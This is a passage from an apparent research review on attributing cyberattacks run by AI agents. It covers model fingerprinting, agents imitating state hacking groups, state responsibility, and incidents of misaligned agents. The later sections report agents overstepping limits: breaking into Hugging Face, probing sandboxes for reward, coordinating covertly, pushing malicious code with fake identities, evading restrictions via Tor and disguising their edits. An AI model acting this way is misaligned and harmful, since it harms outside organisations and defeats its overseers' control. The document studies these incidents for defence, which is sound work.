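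### When the agent gives a false name

An operator may anticipate such questions, so Pasquini and colleagues told six models to hide their identity and give the name of another real model. They used three false names, none of which belonged to the 15 models in the main test. The agents gave the false name in 92% of runs.

| Evidence | No instruction | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | 95% | 8% |
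| Writing | 81% | 77% |
| Combined rule | 100% | 8% |

The combined rule failed because it used the writing only when the declared name was missing or invalid. A false but valid name therefore overrode the writing, which was better evidence. The researchers suggest accepting a name only if they hold a template for that model, which raised accuracy to 79%.

That improvement depends on which false names agents give, because an agent that falsely names one of the 15 listed models would still pass. Checking every declaration against the agent's writing would be safer. If an agent claims to be one model but writes much more like another, the declaration is doubtful and somebody may be trying to hide the model.

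The 77% may not hold for deceptive attackers in general, because this test used only six of the models, a single task, and templates built from every model, harness and task. These conditions help explain why writing identified models so much better here than in the main test, even when agents weren't told to lie. Also, the operators' prompt told agents to hide their name but didn't ask them to write differently.

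### Commands, pauses and repairs

Many intruders will never fill in a form, so other researchers have looked for identifying patterns in what agents do. Trace, a system by Ediga and Chattopadhyay, examines the commands that an agent runs on a honeypot. Pasquini and colleagues report that it identified the right model family in 98% of sessions. The test covered only seven models, one from each family, in a single scenario that resembled a hacking exercise. It doesn't show whether Trace could recognise another model from the same family or distinguish between two models in one family.

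Lugoloobi and colleagues had agents built on 14 models do harmless tasks in a web browser, answering questions on Wikipedia and shopping on Amazon. A script on each page recorded clicks, scrolling, keystrokes and the time between them. The classifier used to identify the model relied most on timing, such as how long the agent waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied.

The classifier's F1 score is high only if it finds most of a model's sessions and is usually right when it names that model. The average score across models was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task. The "up to 96%" in the paper's abstract refers to one model that was unusually easy to recognise. The average score rose from 27% after ten recorded events to 72% after a hundred, so a short visit may reveal little about which model is responsible.

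Random delays made a classifier trained on ordinary sessions much less accurate. After retraining on delayed sessions, it regained most of its accuracy by relying more on where agents clicked and which keys they used. A defender could also retrain a classifier this way, but only with labelled examples of the new behaviour.

Zhao, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *AgentTrace*, use errors to identify the model instead. They instruct an agent to copy an awkward string of characters exactly into a command. Models divide text into fragments in different ways, so some garble the string, and the program that receives it reports an error. The model then tries to repair the command. Two versions of Llama 3 made the same initial mistakes, but the smaller one tended to cut the string short repeatedly, while the larger one more often corrected the formatting.

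AgentTrace identified the model correctly 96% of the time in a test of six older models, even though the researchers had told the models other than GPT-4o to claim to be GPT-4o. Its accuracy was 67% when it used only the first error. A victim can't order an intruder to copy strings, but it can see how the intruder responds to errors on the victim's servers, as Sysdig did with JadePuffer's failed login.

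### Do fingerprints carry over to new conditions?

An attacker may use a task, harness or model that the defender has never recorded. Few studies have tested all three.

| Method | Unseen tasks | Unseen harnesses | Unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shibboleth, writing only | 36% to 54% | 41% to 51% | Always chooses a known model |
| Trace | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Browser actions and timing | 41% to 56% on the same website, 26% to 30% on the other | 10% to 21%, about chance | Usually better than chance, but weak |
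| AgentTrace | 96% with new strings | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wang and colleagues' coding tests | Tester sets the tasks | Not tested | About 80% balanced accuracy |

In the browser results, a classifier trained on agents in one harness was almost useless on the same models in another, so a high score from a single setting may be misleading. Training on both harnesses raised the score to between 74% and 81%, so a defender can prepare for several harnesses but has to know which ones. Shibboleth's writing classifier lost much less accuracy in a new harness, perhaps because a harness affects how an agent clicks more than how it words a risk assessment.

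Wang and colleagues most directly tested how attribution handles unknown models. Their method fingerprints a coding agent by giving it three kinds of small task and recording whether it checks its work, how it handles a temporary failure, and what it does when a test contradicts its instructions. The method chose the right model out of 24 in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the harness. They then put only 16 models on the list and allowed the method to answer "unknown". In the OpenCode harness, it correctly identified 76% of the fingerprints from listed models. It answered "unknown" for 85% of those from unlisted models and wrongly matched the rest. The average of 76% and 85%, called *balanced accuracy*, is about 80%.

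A declaration can name a model that no classifier has been trained to recognize. In a small live deployment, one of Pasquini and colleagues' decoys identified an attacker as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness. Their tests had included neither the model nor the harness.

### Modified and mixed models

Attackers often modify their models. The operator behind BOSSAI, for example, used abliterated ones. Abliteration may leave most of a model's style intact, since its purpose is to remove refusals. But none of these studies compared a released model with a modified copy, so it isn't known how well a template for the original would identify the copy.

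Heavier training could make models harder to tell apart. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared ten coding agents and reported that similar models, and models distilled from one another, solve problems in more similar ways. A defender might therefore mistake a distilled copy for the original. Wang and colleagues cite a demonstration that a company can tune a weaker model to imitate another model's fingerprint, but they didn't test their own method against this kind of imitation.

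An attacker may also mix models, as VAPOR PANDA did. Shibboleth averages all the texts from one attack, so the fingerprint could resemble neither model. If the templates of two models were (2, 0) and (0, 2), an equal mixture would be (1, 1), which might match a third model exactly. The defender could classify each text separately instead, but short texts contain less evidence. Wang and colleagues leave mixed models to future work.

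### What does a match prove?

Suppose that two companies suffer attacks and both identify the same model. This is some evidence that one operator was behind both, but how much depends on how common the model is. If the model drives a share q of all agent attacks, an unrelated second attacker would use it with probability q. The same operator would use it again with probability at most 1. The match therefore multiplies the odds of a common operator by

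P(same model | same operator) / P(same model | different operators) ≤ 1/q.

The table shows how the largest possible factor changes two starting estimates of the probability that the attacks share an operator. The usage shares are hypothetical because nobody has reliable figures for how often attackers use each model.

| Model's share of attacks | Largest factor | If the probability was 1% | If the probability was 50% |
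|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3.3 | 3% | 77% |
| 2% | 50 | 34% | 98% |

So if two attacks used the same popular model, the companies can conclude little about whether the same operator ran both unless they already have other reasons to connect them. Even if the model is rare, the attacks probably had different operators if they were picked from a large collection of unrelated attacks.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

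- The operator always uses the same model. If the chance of reusing it is only 60%, the factors fall to 2 and 30.
- Unrelated attackers choose their models independently, and q describes attackers like these. A model that drives 2% of attacks worldwide might drive 40% of those by users of one framework, and the factor among them would be at most 2.5.
- The defender has identified both models correctly.

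The last assumption matters most for rare models. Suppose the classifier recognises each model 77% of the time and spreads its mistakes evenly over the other 14. It then mislabels about 1.6% of each model's attacks as any given other model. If a model is behind 2% of attacks, the classifier names it correctly in 0.02 × 0.77 ≈ 1.5% of all attacks and wrongly in 0.98 × 0.016 ≈ 1.6%. About half of the attacks with that label therefore come from other models. The same base-rate problem occurs in intrusion detection, where attacks are rare.

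If the first attack has the label, an unrelated second attack would then have it too with probability 0.032, the sum of those shares. If the same operator uses the same model again, that probability rises to 0.49 × 0.77 + 0.51 × 0.016 ≈ 0.39. The factor is therefore 0.39/0.032, or about 12 instead of 50. For the model with a 30% share, the same errors reduce the factor only from 3.3 to 3.0.

If two attacks used different models, that is also only weak evidence against a common operator, since operators change models. If an operator reuses a model 60% of the time, and two unrelated attackers use different models 90% of the time, a mismatch roughly halves the odds of a common operator (0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44).

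Identifying the harness as well as the model helps, but treating the two as independent can count the same evidence twice. If 30% of attackers use a certain model, 20% use a certain harness, and the choices are independent, an unrelated attacker would use both with probability 0.06. A match on both could then multiply the odds that the same attacker is responsible by up to about 17. If half of the attackers who use that model also use that harness, the probability is 0.15 and the factor is at most about 6.7.

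Text that the operator wrote, such as a hidden prompt, would be stronger evidence than either. Unrelated attackers may well choose the same popular model, but they are unlikely to use the same long prompt unless both copied it from a public framework. White and colleagues try to detect whether two chatbots run exactly the same hidden prompt.

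## Can an attack be traced to the people behind it?

Investigators can sometimes trace an attack by AI agents to a person or a government, but rarely from the victim's records alone. Agents weaken the clues in an attack's methods, such as coding style and choice of techniques, but do less to hide the accounts, servers and payments behind the attack.

### Three questions in one

"Who did it?" can mean three things, which need different evidence:

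- Did the same attacker cause two incidents? A shared server or program may settle this without giving anyone a name.
- Which person or organisation acted?
- Is a state responsible in law? This depends on how the people who acted were connected to a government.

A fingerprint of the attacker's model can help to link incidents, but it names neither a person nor a state.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) uses a hypothetical case to show that investigators can identify who carried out an attack without knowing who ordered it. In 2012 the Shamoon malware disabled 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, and a group called the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed the attack. Suppose Saudi investigators discovered that the group was a handful of Shia activists living in Saudi Arabia. They would know who had acted, but prejudice might lead them to assume that Iran had given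 the orders, even if the evidence didn't show it.

### How analysts reach a judgement

Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three levels. Technical analysts establish how the intruder got in, what the code does and which servers it contacts. Operational analysts combine these findings with other information and develop competing explanations. Senior analysts and officials then judge who was responsible and why. The conclusions become less certain at each level because analysts can seldom infer a motive from code.

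Analysts usually group incidents into a campaign when they share infrastructure, methods and types of target. Companies draw the boundaries differently, so one may see a single group where another sees two.

Identifying the people behind an attack usually takes evidence from outside the victim's network. In Moonlight Maze, a campaign discovered in 1998, foreign spies broke into US government systems. Investigators started with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and old overhead images of suspect buildings, which might show newly installed communications equipment. Together, this evidence pointed to the Russian government.

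In 2014, a CrowdStrike researcher traced an intruder from a single nickname, "cpyy". Registration data linked the nickname to a real name, and an online photo album under that name showed military hats and an office building. The researcher matched the building to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Each step depended on a different source, and the researcher could not have gotten the photos or the building's identity from the intruder's code alone.

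Security companies have made this process more systematic. Trend Micro's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes scoring each piece of evidence and testing the conclusion against alternative explanations. It organises the evidence with the Diamond Model, whose four corners are the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims.

Analysts also have to say how confident they are, and some don't do so clearly. Deepwatch, a security company, summarised research by Hunt.io on a campaign that used Claude Code, a DeepSeek model and 13 servers in Hong Kong. Deepwatch attributed the campaign "with high confidence to suspected Chinese state-sponsored operators". A reader can't tell from this whether the link to the state is well established or only suspected. The servers and the model don't establish that link, since anyone can rent a server in Hong Kong or use DeepSeek.

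### What agents do to each kind of evidence

Coding style is much less useful for identifying attackers when an agent writes the code. Researchers were reasonably sure that the same people wrote the malware Stuxnet and Duqu, because the two programs shared important modules that were not widely available. An agent's coding style reflects a model that thousands of other people may use, and an agent can also copy a known group's malware from a published description. *How 'Vibe-Coded' Copycat Attacks Could Muddy the Cyber Waters* (Williams, 2025) reports that Trend Micro gave a model the company's own research papers and got convincing imitations, though they would have needed some human work to function. But a private program that the operator keeps reusing, such as VAPOR PANDA's backdoor, can still link incidents.

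Language errors are disappearing too. In 2014, Kaspersky exposed an espionage program called Careto, in which it had found Spanish slang and Spanish computer settings. A model writes fluently in many languages, so an operator's own slang or mistakes needn't reach the victim. They may remain in the prompts, which the victim doesn't normally see.

Working hours used to suggest where an intruder lived. When the United States charged five Chinese army officers in 2014, it noted that their malware checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours and stopped at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. Agents can work all night, but the people who direct them still sleep. In the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025, operators made perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion. If five decisions came at random times of day, the chance that all five would fall within some eight-hour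 span is 5 × (1/3)⁴, or about 6%. An analyst would therefore need decisions from several intrusions to be confident of a daily schedule, which would still suggest only a time zone, not a country.

Investigators can no longer infer much about an attack's operator from its sophistication. *Two Dudes and a GPU*, an essay by the founder of the security company Nebulock, argues that attackers can now rent skill they don't have. A polished intrusion may show only that somebody had access to a good model. Some attacks still require things few people can get, which narrows the list of suspects. Stuxnet's makers needed unpublished details of Iran's nuclear centrifuges and probably similar machines for testing, neither of which an ordinary criminal could get from a chatbot.

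Techniques also become less reliable evidence of who is behind an attack, because a shared agent can make separate attackers look alike and a single attacker look different at each victim. In Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder*, David Kasabji, the company's head of threat intelligence, suggests studying how an agent makes decisions, such as how many times it fails before changing its approach. That could help investigators recognise an agent, but attacks by two customers of the same agent would probably show the same patterns.

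Infrastructure remains useful for tracing an attack because somebody has to obtain it. A hosting company may have registration details and logs for a rented server, whereas a hijacked computer leads investigators first to its innocent owner. Agents can switch addresses within minutes, but an operator who rents more servers to allow this also leaves more records. If each rented server had an independent 1% chance of exposing the operator, ten servers would do so with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, and a hundred with probability of about 63%.

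AI agents change the payment trail less than they change other evidence. Somebody still pays for the servers and perhaps for the model, and an extortionist has to collect the ransom. Bitcoin's public ledger records every transfer without naming the owners, so investigators may get a name only when the money reaches an exchange that checks its customers' identities. Stolen payment cards and services that mix many people's coins make tracing harder, and espionage involves no ransom to trace. A ransom note can also mislead investigators if the model invented the payment address, as may have happened with JADEPUFFER.

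An account with a commercial AI provider can reveal far more than any one victim's logs, because the provider sees the prompts and can connect attacks on unrelated organisations. But operators can hide behind stolen accounts or resellers, and those who run an open-weight model on their own hardware need no account. One person may also control many agents. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a case in which 17,000 people controlled about 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly ninety each. In such cases, investigators can trace an agent's name or account to a person only if somebody keeps a record of who owns the agent.

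The choice of targets can reveal what an attacker wants. One espionage program discovered in 2014 searched its victims' files for "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue". But an agent may choose some of the victims itself. In a campaign that Unit 42 reported in July 2026, an agent looked for widely installed software with a known flaw. It chose a program with 25,209 exposed copies in China and probed about 40 of them. The agent's search criteria reveal little about the operator's interests. The operator's manual attacks are better evidence of intent because they repeatedly targeted one Malaysian government body over several days.

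### Can an agent pass for a known group?

If a group can be identified by its techniques, an agent that reads a description of the group might be able to impersonate it. Balassone and colleagues tested this with three Russian groups (APT28, APT29 and APT44), one Chinese group (APT41) and one North Korean group (Lazarus). They built a prompt for each group from its page in MITRE's catalogue and gave it to an attacking agent running Claude Opus 4.6.

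The agents attacked two cyber ranges, which are realistic practice networks. One imitated a technology company, and the other imitated a healthcare provider and a government agency in a military exercise. A defending agent started 30 minutes before each attack. Five groups, two ranges and two defender models made 20 runs of about six hours each.

The researchers measured similarity by *precision*:

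precision = observed techniques that appear in the group's profile / all observed techniques.

On the company network, the results were:

| Group the agent imitated | Techniques observed | In that group's profile | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT29 | 41 | 33 | 80% |
| APT28 | 45 | 32 | 71% |
| APT41 | 42 | 27 | 64% |
| APT44 | 42 | 25 | 60% |
| Lazarus | 38 | 21 | 55% |

The attackers won all ten runs on the company network. On the military network, every run ended in a successful defence or a stalemate, mostly because the agents couldn't move between the network's sections. Some of those attacks showed only three techniques, so an analyst would have almost nothing to compare with a profile.

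Balassone and colleagues report that every attack started by scanning the network, listing its services and guessing passwords. In eight of the ten company runs, the agent also took over the defender's monitoring software, Velociraptor, and used it to send commands. None of the five profiles included instructions to do this.

The researchers conclude that individuals can now act like well-known state groups, and that this fundamentally undermines attribution based on techniques. But they make two arguments that are in tension. They argue that the agents imitated the groups well enough to deceive an analyst, and also that the agents behaved too much alike for an analyst to tell them apart.

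The evidence for successful imitation is weak because precision compares an attack only with the group it was meant to resemble. Suppose 32 of an agent's 45 techniques appear in APT28's profile, and 31 of those 32 also appear in APT29's. The 71% match with APT28 would then give an analyst almost no reason to attribute the attack to APT28 rather than APT29. The study describes logging in with stolen password hashes as a sign of the APT28 profile, but in its own records, agents imitating APT41, APT44 and Lazarus did the same.

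The evidence that the agents behaved alike is better, but it comes from one attacking model and mainly one harness, which the researchers' team developed. In a preliminary test with another harness, the researchers reproduced the distinctive traits of two of the five groups.

Real investigators would have more evidence to work with than the study provided. The agents used no custom malware or encrypted command channels, and they didn't send phishing emails to get into the company network. A practice network also has no ransom payments, rented servers or political motives. The experiment shows that techniques alone are weak evidence of who is behind an attack, but not that attribution fails when analysts combine techniques with other evidence. Balassone and colleagues leave open whether agents will make attribution "obsolete or merely more difficult".

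### Planting evidence before agents

Attackers were already imitating each other before AI agents. On 9 February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer struck the opening of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. Analysts soon found similarities to malware from several groups. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) noted that this mixture might be deliberate.

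The most striking clue pointed to Lazarus. Many Windows programs contain a *Rich header*, which lists the tools used to build the program. According to SecurityWeek, the header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component exactly matched one from Lazarus malware and appeared in no other file in Kaspersky's database.

Kaspersky's researchers explain on Securelist how they compared the header with the rest of the program. The header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from the 1990s. But the program referred to a library that did not exist when that product came out, and its start-up code came from the 2010 version. The attackers must have copied the header from the Lazarus file. Kaspersky also found another copy of the component, apparently built less than two hours after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels. It had a genuine header, probably because the attackers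 were in a hurry and forgot to fake it.

The attackers' infrastructure was more informative. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* reports that they used a private network service and a hosting company that both accepted Bitcoin, as Sofacy (also called APT28) appeared to have done before. Kaspersky still left the attribution open.

In October 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* announced charges against members of Russia's military intelligence agency. Prosecutors accused two of them of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer. The British government also blamed the agency, according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*. The officers belonged to the unit known as APT44. If the charges are correct, the infrastructure had pointed to the right agency but the wrong unit, APT28. Several governments and technology companies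 helped with the investigation, which took more than two years.

Imitation also reduces the value of genuine evidence. Suppose a certain trace appears in 90% of a group's real attacks and in 1% of attacks by others who aren't imitating the group. If a share f of the other attackers do imitate it, and are equally likely to leave the trace, then finding the trace multiplies the odds that the group is responsible by

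0.9 / [0.9f + 0.01(1 − f)].

| Share of other attackers who imitate the group | Factor |
|---|---|
| None | 90 |
| 1% | 48 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 2 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why easy imitation matters even if few attackers try it. An operator might only have to tell an agent to copy another group's names, timing and tools. Kasabji calls the result *attribution poisoning*. A convincing forgery is still difficult because the code, servers and targets all have to be consistent. In the Olympic Destroyer malware, for example, two parts of a single file contradicted each other.

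### How investigators identified two attackers

Anthropic identified the operators of GTG-1002 from activity on its own service. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The operators chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. They told Claude that they worked for security companies, and they split the attack into tasks that each looked harmless.

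A victim would have seen only its own part of the campaign, carried out mostly with common open-source tools. Anthropic could see the operators' accounts and their requests about many targets. It detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and spent ten days mapping the campaign, banning accounts as it found them.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group, but it published no evidence for the link to China. The request rates and division of labour described in its report help to show that an agent did most of the work, but not who employed the operators, so outsiders have to take that part on trust. Publishing more evidence might show attackers how Anthropic recognises them, although Rid and Buchanan argue that openness makes an attribution more credible and lets other researchers improve it.

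Anthropic has continued to track attackers this way, and its September 2026 misuse report covered more than 30 numbered groups. But Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so it loses track of an operator who switches to another company's model. Neither company may realise that the two sets of accounts belong to the same operator.

The identification Unit 42 published in July 2026 relied on a mistake. An operator who controlled an agent through the messaging service Telegram sent it a command, and the agent responded by starting a public file server from the operator's home folder instead of a separate one. This exposed access keys, target lists, command history and the agent's session logs. In IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, Andy Piazza of Unit 42 said the researchers could read the instructions the attacker had given the models.

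Unit 42 identified the DeepSeek model and the Hermes Agent harness, and linked the operator to two aliases and a public software project that collects reports of new flaws. It concluded that the operator was an opportunistic, Chinese-speaking attacker based in Zhuhai, and did not accuse a government. It cites the operator's activity on the code-sharing site GitHub but doesn't explain how that activity points to Zhuhai in particular.

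The operator had otherwise tried to leave few traces by emptying folders after use, reaching Claude and OpenAI's models through a proxy, and turning off a setting that labels Claude Code's traffic. Even so, OpenAI had already disabled an account it believes belonged to the same campaign.

Agents often keep detailed records of their work, which makes such mistakes more revealing. VPNCentral's *Hackers Used Claude and Codex Agents in Real-World Exploitation* describes an attacker who copied whole agent installations onto servers that the attacker didn't fully control. Researchers recovered more than 1,000 sessions, some of which included work on a résumé and job applications. But the attacker remained unnamed in the case that iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op* describes, even though researchers found an exposed server that documented more than 900 successful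 attacks.

### Will attribution become harder?

Kasabji expects attribution to become harder for most organisations. They may still be able to link incidents and work out what an attacker wants, but naming the operator could require data held by AI providers, cloud companies and governments. The argument in *Two Dudes and a GPU* also implies that attribution will get harder, because skill used to distinguish states from small criminal groups and may no longer do so.

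Others think agents mainly expose analysts' bad methods. Trend Micro's *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?* accepts that AI makes copying easier but says this confuses only analysts who rely solely on techniques or indicators. Robert McArdle, a threat researcher at Trend Micro, told Williams that analysts who can link all four corners of the Diamond Model are "probably right", while those who only match files will now be wrong far more often. Before such agents existed, Rid and Buchanan similarly argued that an intruder needs to make only one mistake for an investigator to find it.

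These positions overlap. Kasabji also expects targets, timing and motives to remain useful, and Trend Micro doesn't claim that techniques alone are enough. The difference depends partly on who is investigating. Unlike a government, a hospital can't demand a hosting company's customer records or search an AI provider's accounts, so it loses more when code and techniques become unreliable as evidence.

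The optimists' argument is weakest when the attacker is a careful spy who runs an open-weight model on private hardware, works through hijacked servers and demands no money. Such a spy leaves few accounts or payments to trace and is less likely to appear in published cases.

### When is a state responsible?

Correctly identifying the attackers may not settle whether a state is legally responsible. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own officials and of private people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. A state isn't responsible merely because the attackers live there or because its government approves of what they did.

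Using an agent doesn't change this test. If a military intelligence officer sets an agent to attack a foreign ministry, the state can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software. If a private group runs the same agent, an accuser needs evidence that a government instructed or controlled the group, such as an intercepted order or an insider's testimony. Agents could make such evidence scarcer, because one operator with a dozen agents needs fewer colleagues who might talk or send revealing messages.

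Responsibility is harder to establish when the agent does something its operator didn't order. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) distinguishes factual from legal causation. A state's conduct is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. It is a legal cause if its connection to the harm was direct and foreseeable enough to justify holding the state responsible.

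Suppose a state's officers tell an agent to copy a ministry's files, and it also deletes a hospital's database that it finds on the same network. Factual causation is clear, because the deletion would not have happened if the officers hadn't launched the agent. The state might argue that nobody could have foreseen the deletion, but that defence becomes less convincing as more cases of agents exceeding their instructions become public. Specialists are still working out such questions. *The Impact of AI-Enabled Capabilities on the Application of International Law* (Lieber Institute, 2026) reports on a November 2025 workshop on whether AI changes how the law applies to cyber operations.

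Governments may not have time to wait for investigators to trace an attack. Al Habtoor Research Centre warns that a state could mistake automated intrusions in several sectors for preparations for a major crisis, and respond before it knows what has happened. At that point, investigators may not know who launched the agents or whether anyone intended the agents' actions.

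## What changes when an agent misbehaves without an attacker?

An AI agent can break into a computer system without anyone telling it to. Such an agent is *misaligned*, meaning it pursues ends its developer and user didn't intend. The developer can identify the model without a fingerprint, because it has the model's weights, the prompts and a log of what the agent did, and can often rerun the scenario. It is harder for the developer to work out why the agent did it and which other copies might do the same. The victim has only its own telemetry, and may not realise that there is no attacker.

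### One intrusion seen from both ends

In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intruder that took thousands of actions from short-lived machines over a weekend. The company's anomaly detector, which uses a language model to sort alerts, connected several separate signals. Staff then used AI agents to review more than 17,000 recorded events and work out what the intruder had touched.

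This was good defensive work, but it didn't reveal who was responsible. Hugging Face didn't know which model the intruder used. It considered a commercial model tricked into ignoring its safeguards and an open-weight model without any, but both were wrong. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

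OpenAI later gave access to METR, which evaluates AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) uses evidence that no victim could have collected.

| | Hugging Face on 16 July | METR in August |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Over 17,000 events on its own systems | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged |
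| Model | Unknown | About 95% the research model, 5% GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Assigned task | Unknown | Hacking exercises, many of them impossible |
| Reason for the attack | Unknown | Mainly to learn how the exercises were scored |

OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on a server that supplied software packages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They had already worked out how to generate the answers to their exercises, but didn't submit them because they believed an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI hadn't switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks without attacking Hugging Face.

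### Ten weeks of warnings

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file |
| About 26 May | Agents reached the internet through the server, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity |
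| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network. Staff traced it to the exercises and the message board, but advised that the run needn't stop |
| 5–6 July | After the server failed, staff found that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt it and blocked the flaw |
| 7 July | The exercises resumed |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board on the rebuilt server |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
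| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | The two companies linked their investigations |

Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the break-in before OpenAI, the developer, did. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. The alert two days later went off only because the agents went on to attack OpenAI's own systems.

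The companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI's agents through conventional indicators, without needing to recognise the model's style or predict its next step. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored in an account with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because the intruder had taken them. Hugging Face's own records also contained the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account.

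OpenAI's detection tools raised alerts on 27 June and again on 5 July, but the leaders responsible for incidents didn't realize that agents were coordinating. OpenAI now accepts that it could have acted sooner on some early signals.

### Choosing among causes

For a developer, attribution mostly means working out which of several causes produced the behaviour.

| Possible cause | What to look for in the records | What to change when rerunning the scenario |
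|---|---|---|
| The user's instruction | A request for the harmful act, or a goal that seems to require it | The wording of the task |
| Text planted by a third party | A web page, email or file whose instructions the agent starts to follow | Remove the text |
| A fault in the harness or surroundings | A missing file, a broken tool, a connection that should be closed | Repair the fault |
| The model's own tendencies | Similar behaviour across tasks and harnesses | The model |

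These causes can combine. In the Hugging Face case, the instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified flaw in each exercise, so they don't explain the attack. No outsider had planted any text, but messages from other agents had a similar effect. METR notes that agents may have treated these messages as instructions, and a researcher suggested that training agents to collaborate could explain why.

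Faulty exercises clearly contributed. Of the 898 exercises, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. An unsolved exercise was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join the board, presumably because they spent longer looking for a way around an impossible task.

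OpenAI traced the model's tendencies to its training. One agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a practice website, but the site offered no way to set one. The agent found that its browser had full control of the machine, used that control to change the time, and earned a reward. Reviews of one training run found that this kind of probing became more common as training went on. Sharing information through improvised channels also became more serious.

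The agents' behavior still depended heavily on their harness and instructions. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that using those of its commercial coding product could reduce attacks on infrastructure by more than 99%. A tendency learned in training may therefore stay hidden in one harness and cause serious trouble in another.

The training explanation is plausible but depends on OpenAI's own account. METR's investigation didn't cover training, and its researchers couldn't query the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. That was a sensible precaution, but OpenAI gave up the ability to rerun the scenario, one of a developer's main advantages. According to The Decoder, METR wants future inquiries to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes address its causes. METR expects a full inquiry to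 take weeks or months.

Sometimes the most obvious cause is a fault in the agent's environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems. The prompts told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in the test had connected them to the real internet.

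### When the victim hears late

Hugging Face had noticed its intruder within days, so it had credentials and addresses to compare when OpenAI called. Other victims may notice nothing. For example, if an agent copied records from a government data portal and the portal's owner learned of it only when the developer called three months later, the owner might already have deleted the relevant logs. Even complete logs would show only which records the agent requested, not what task it was working on or whether a person had asked for those records, so the owner would have to rely on the developer to explain the cause.

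### Replaying an attack on a real project

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was able to rerun one of its own incidents. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, deliberately giving them internet access and switching off the filters that block misuse. In ten runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. Nine of those ten were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

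In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The agent had used Tor to get round restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, and this workaround triggered the alert. Staff ended every run within an hour of the alert.

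AISI found that in several runs, its own badly configured prompt had led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the necessary instructions, so the prompt can't be the whole explanation.

Another possible explanation was that Mythos 5 thought the people it targeted weren't real. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rebuilding the scenario as a simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5.

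A mistaken belief is therefore unlikely to explain all the attacks. But the model gave those answers when asked, and it may not have considered the question in the same way while attacking.

The targets in the replay really were simulated, so if a later model attacked them less often, its lower rate could reflect better behaviour or better recognition of tests. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking bad behaviour seriously as evidence of misalignment even when the model says it is in a simulation. A monitor that accepted such statements would have excused the attack on the software project.

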